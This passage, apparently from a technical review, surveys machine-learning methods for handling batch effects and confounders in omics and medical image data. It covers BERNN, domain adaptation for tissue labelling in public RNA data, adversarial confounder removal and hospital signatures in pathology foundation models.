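In *BERNN*, Pelletier, Leclercq and colleagues (2024) compared a family of such networks on protein and metabolite measurements. Some used an adversary with gradient reversal. Others used an inverse triplet loss, which pulls each sample towards one from a different batch and pushes it away from one in its own batch. They kept each batch entirely within one of the training, validation and test sets, and compared the networks with random forests and linear support vector machines, with and without batch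 correction.

| Samples | Task | Batches | Result in held-out batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human spinal fluid | Alzheimer's dementia or unimpaired cognition | 22 | Improved, most with an adversary |
| 568 patients | Colorectal cancer or chronic enteritis | 3 | Improved, most with inverse triplet loss |
| 72 chemical and biological samples, measured repeatedly | Six kinds of material | 7 | Improved, most with inverse triplet loss |
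| 372 mouse livers | High-fat or ordinary diet | 7 | Raw data already worked well |
| Eight tissue mixtures, measured repeatedly | Which mixture | 78 | Raw data already worked almost perfectly |

The networks helped in the three datasets where batch effects had stopped ordinary classifiers from working in new batches. No single design was best on every dataset, and the details of training made a large difference. On the Alzheimer's data, an earlier adversarial network had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.1 in validation (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the researchers' rewritten version of it scored 0.37.

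Removing more of the batch signal often made classification worse. ComBat and Harmony, another correction method, mixed the batches best in several datasets but lost much of the information needed to classify the samples. The lower limit on error predicts this tradeoff when batches have different shares of each class, as they did in the Alzheimer's data. But two versions of ComBat, written in different programming languages, gave very different results, so some of ComBat's poor performance may come from the software or its settings.

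These held-out batches were also an easier test than data from a new hospital would be. In a warm-up phase, the networks trained on profiles from every batch, including the test batches, though without their labels. A laboratory that wanted the same benefit would have to retrain the network whenever a new batch arrived. Two of the datasets contained repeated measurements of the same materials across several batches, so those tests measured robustness to new runs but not to new samples.

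### Labelling tissues in public RNA data

In *Bias-invariant RNA-sequencing metadata annotation* (2021), Wartmann, Heins and colleagues wanted to fill in missing labels in the Sequence Read Archive (SRA), a public repository with data from thousands of laboratories. Their main task was to identify which of 16 tissues a sample came from.

One method first trains an encoder and classifier on GTEx, which contains healthy tissue collected under one protocol. It then trains a copy of the encoder on labelled samples from many SRA studies. For example, the copy must place an SRA liver sample closer to a GTEx liver sample than to a GTEx heart sample. This brings studies together within each class, so the lower limit on error doesn't apply.

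The table gives accuracy on studies not used in training, with balanced accuracy in brackets. For the SRA test, models were trained on 30 SRA studies and tested on the other 148. For the test on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), they were trained on all 178 SRA studies.

| Model | Training data | SRA | TCGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | GTEx | 89.3% (76.5%) | 71.8% (63.8%) |
| Linear | GTEx and SRA | 90.8% (78.5%) | 72.5% (65.1%) |
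| Plain neural network | GTEx and SRA | 91.5% (81.7%) | 84.2% (77.3%) |
| Domain adaptation | GTEx and SRA | 92.2% (82.1%) | 87.5% (81.3%) |

Wartmann and colleagues highlight that the domain-adaptation model improved on an earlier method, the linear model trained on GTEx alone, by up to 15.7 percentage points. A plain neural network trained on the same data as the domain-adaptation model gained 12.4 of those points, so domain adaptation itself added 3.3. On the SRA studies it added 0.7 points, which was not a significant difference.

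More varied training data helped more than training the network to ignore batch did. A plain network trained on the 30 SRA studies was 74.8% accurate on TCGA. Adding 5,480 GTEx samples raised this to 76.4%, while adding 1,531 samples from the other SRA studies raised it to 83.2%. The linear model was more accurate than the neural networks at predicting patients' sex on TCGA.

The researchers also tried adversarial training, but it failed. They think the networks had too little data on each source of bias, because the SRA data came from hundreds of studies, many with few samples. Orouji and colleagues consider small samples a general obstacle. Most domain-adaptation methods were developed on tens of thousands or even millions of images or texts, whereas a typical microbiome dataset has dozens to hundreds of samples.

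### When the adversary fails but the signal remains

An adversary that does no better than chance shows only that this network, trained in this way, couldn't predict the batch. It may have been too simple or trained too briefly, or the encoder may have changed faster than the adversary could adapt. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each +1 or −1, that have the same sign in batch A and opposite signs in batch B. A linear adversary can do no better than guess, because neither number alone is related to batch. A small decision tree that uses both numbers could identify the batch every time.

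Müller and Berens tested this on images. They built training sets in which 95% of the images had matching labels and confounders, such as fluid around the lungs in one sex and no fluid in the other. After adversarial training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the confounder from the embedding. They used test images with no association between label and confounder, so recognising the disease couldn't help and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

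| Task and confounder | AUC, plain training | AUC, rebalancing | AUC, adversary | Confounder predicted after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, line thickness | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 59% |
| Fluid around the lungs, sex | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Deposits in the retina, artificial image filter | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 76% |

The AUCs come from test images in which the association was reversed, which is the hardest test for a model that uses the shortcut. The adversary improved performance on all three tasks without fully removing the confounder from the embedding, so partial removal can be useful.

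Rebalancing shows the network the rare combinations more often and needs no adversary. It did about as well as adversarial training on two of the tasks and much better on the chest X-rays. The most consistent results, AUCs of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.98, came from combining rebalancing with a penalty on the statistical dependence between two parts of the embedding, one for the disease and one for the confounder.

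Rebalancing should be less effective in most omics studies. The chest X-ray data came from almost 40,000 patients, so even 5% of the images showed many different people. In the 90/10 dataset, rebalancing would show the same ten controls from batch A nine times as often, and the classifier could memorise them.

The safest way to check whether an encoder ignores batch is to freeze it and train several kinds of new classifier to predict the batch from its output, separately among cases and among controls. Even if all of them fail, the encoder may still respond to batches that were not in the data. For example, an encoder trained to ignore the differences between five hospitals may not ignore those at a sixth, which may use a kit that shifts other genes.

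### Foundation models

Foundation models are large networks that developers train on huge unlabelled datasets and then reuse for many tasks. Training such a model on samples from many hospitals may not teach it to ignore the differences between them. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* tested nine foundation models of tumour images, and all of them kept a hospital signature. For most of the models, a linear classifier could tell with more than 90% accuracy which of five sites a piece of lung tumour came from.

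Standardizing the colours of the images lowered this figure, but it stayed above 80% for most models. Standardization had a larger effect on classifiers that compare distances between embeddings than on linear ones, so a developer who used only distance-based classifiers would have overestimated how much of the signature was gone.

The hospital signature also affected cancer detection. Linear classifiers that used the embeddings were more than 90% accurate when each of two hospitals supplied equal numbers of cancerous and normal images for training. Accuracy fell below chance when all the cancerous training images came from one hospital and all the normal ones from the other, and the hospitals were swapped in the test. The hospital was generally easier to identify from newer models' embeddings than from older ones', yet some newer models, such as Virchow and UNI, lost slightly less accuracy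 under moderate confounding, so a stronger signature didn't always mean more reliance on it.

Foundation models for gene expression could have the same problem. They are commonly trained to predict the hidden activity of some genes from the rest. Because a batch can shift many genes at once, recognising the batch makes this easier, so training can favour keeping the signature. The image results can't show how strong the signature would be in gene-expression models. A developer can test whether it matters for a particular disease by comparing a classifier trained on the embeddings with a plain logistic regression trained on the genes, using held-out studies.
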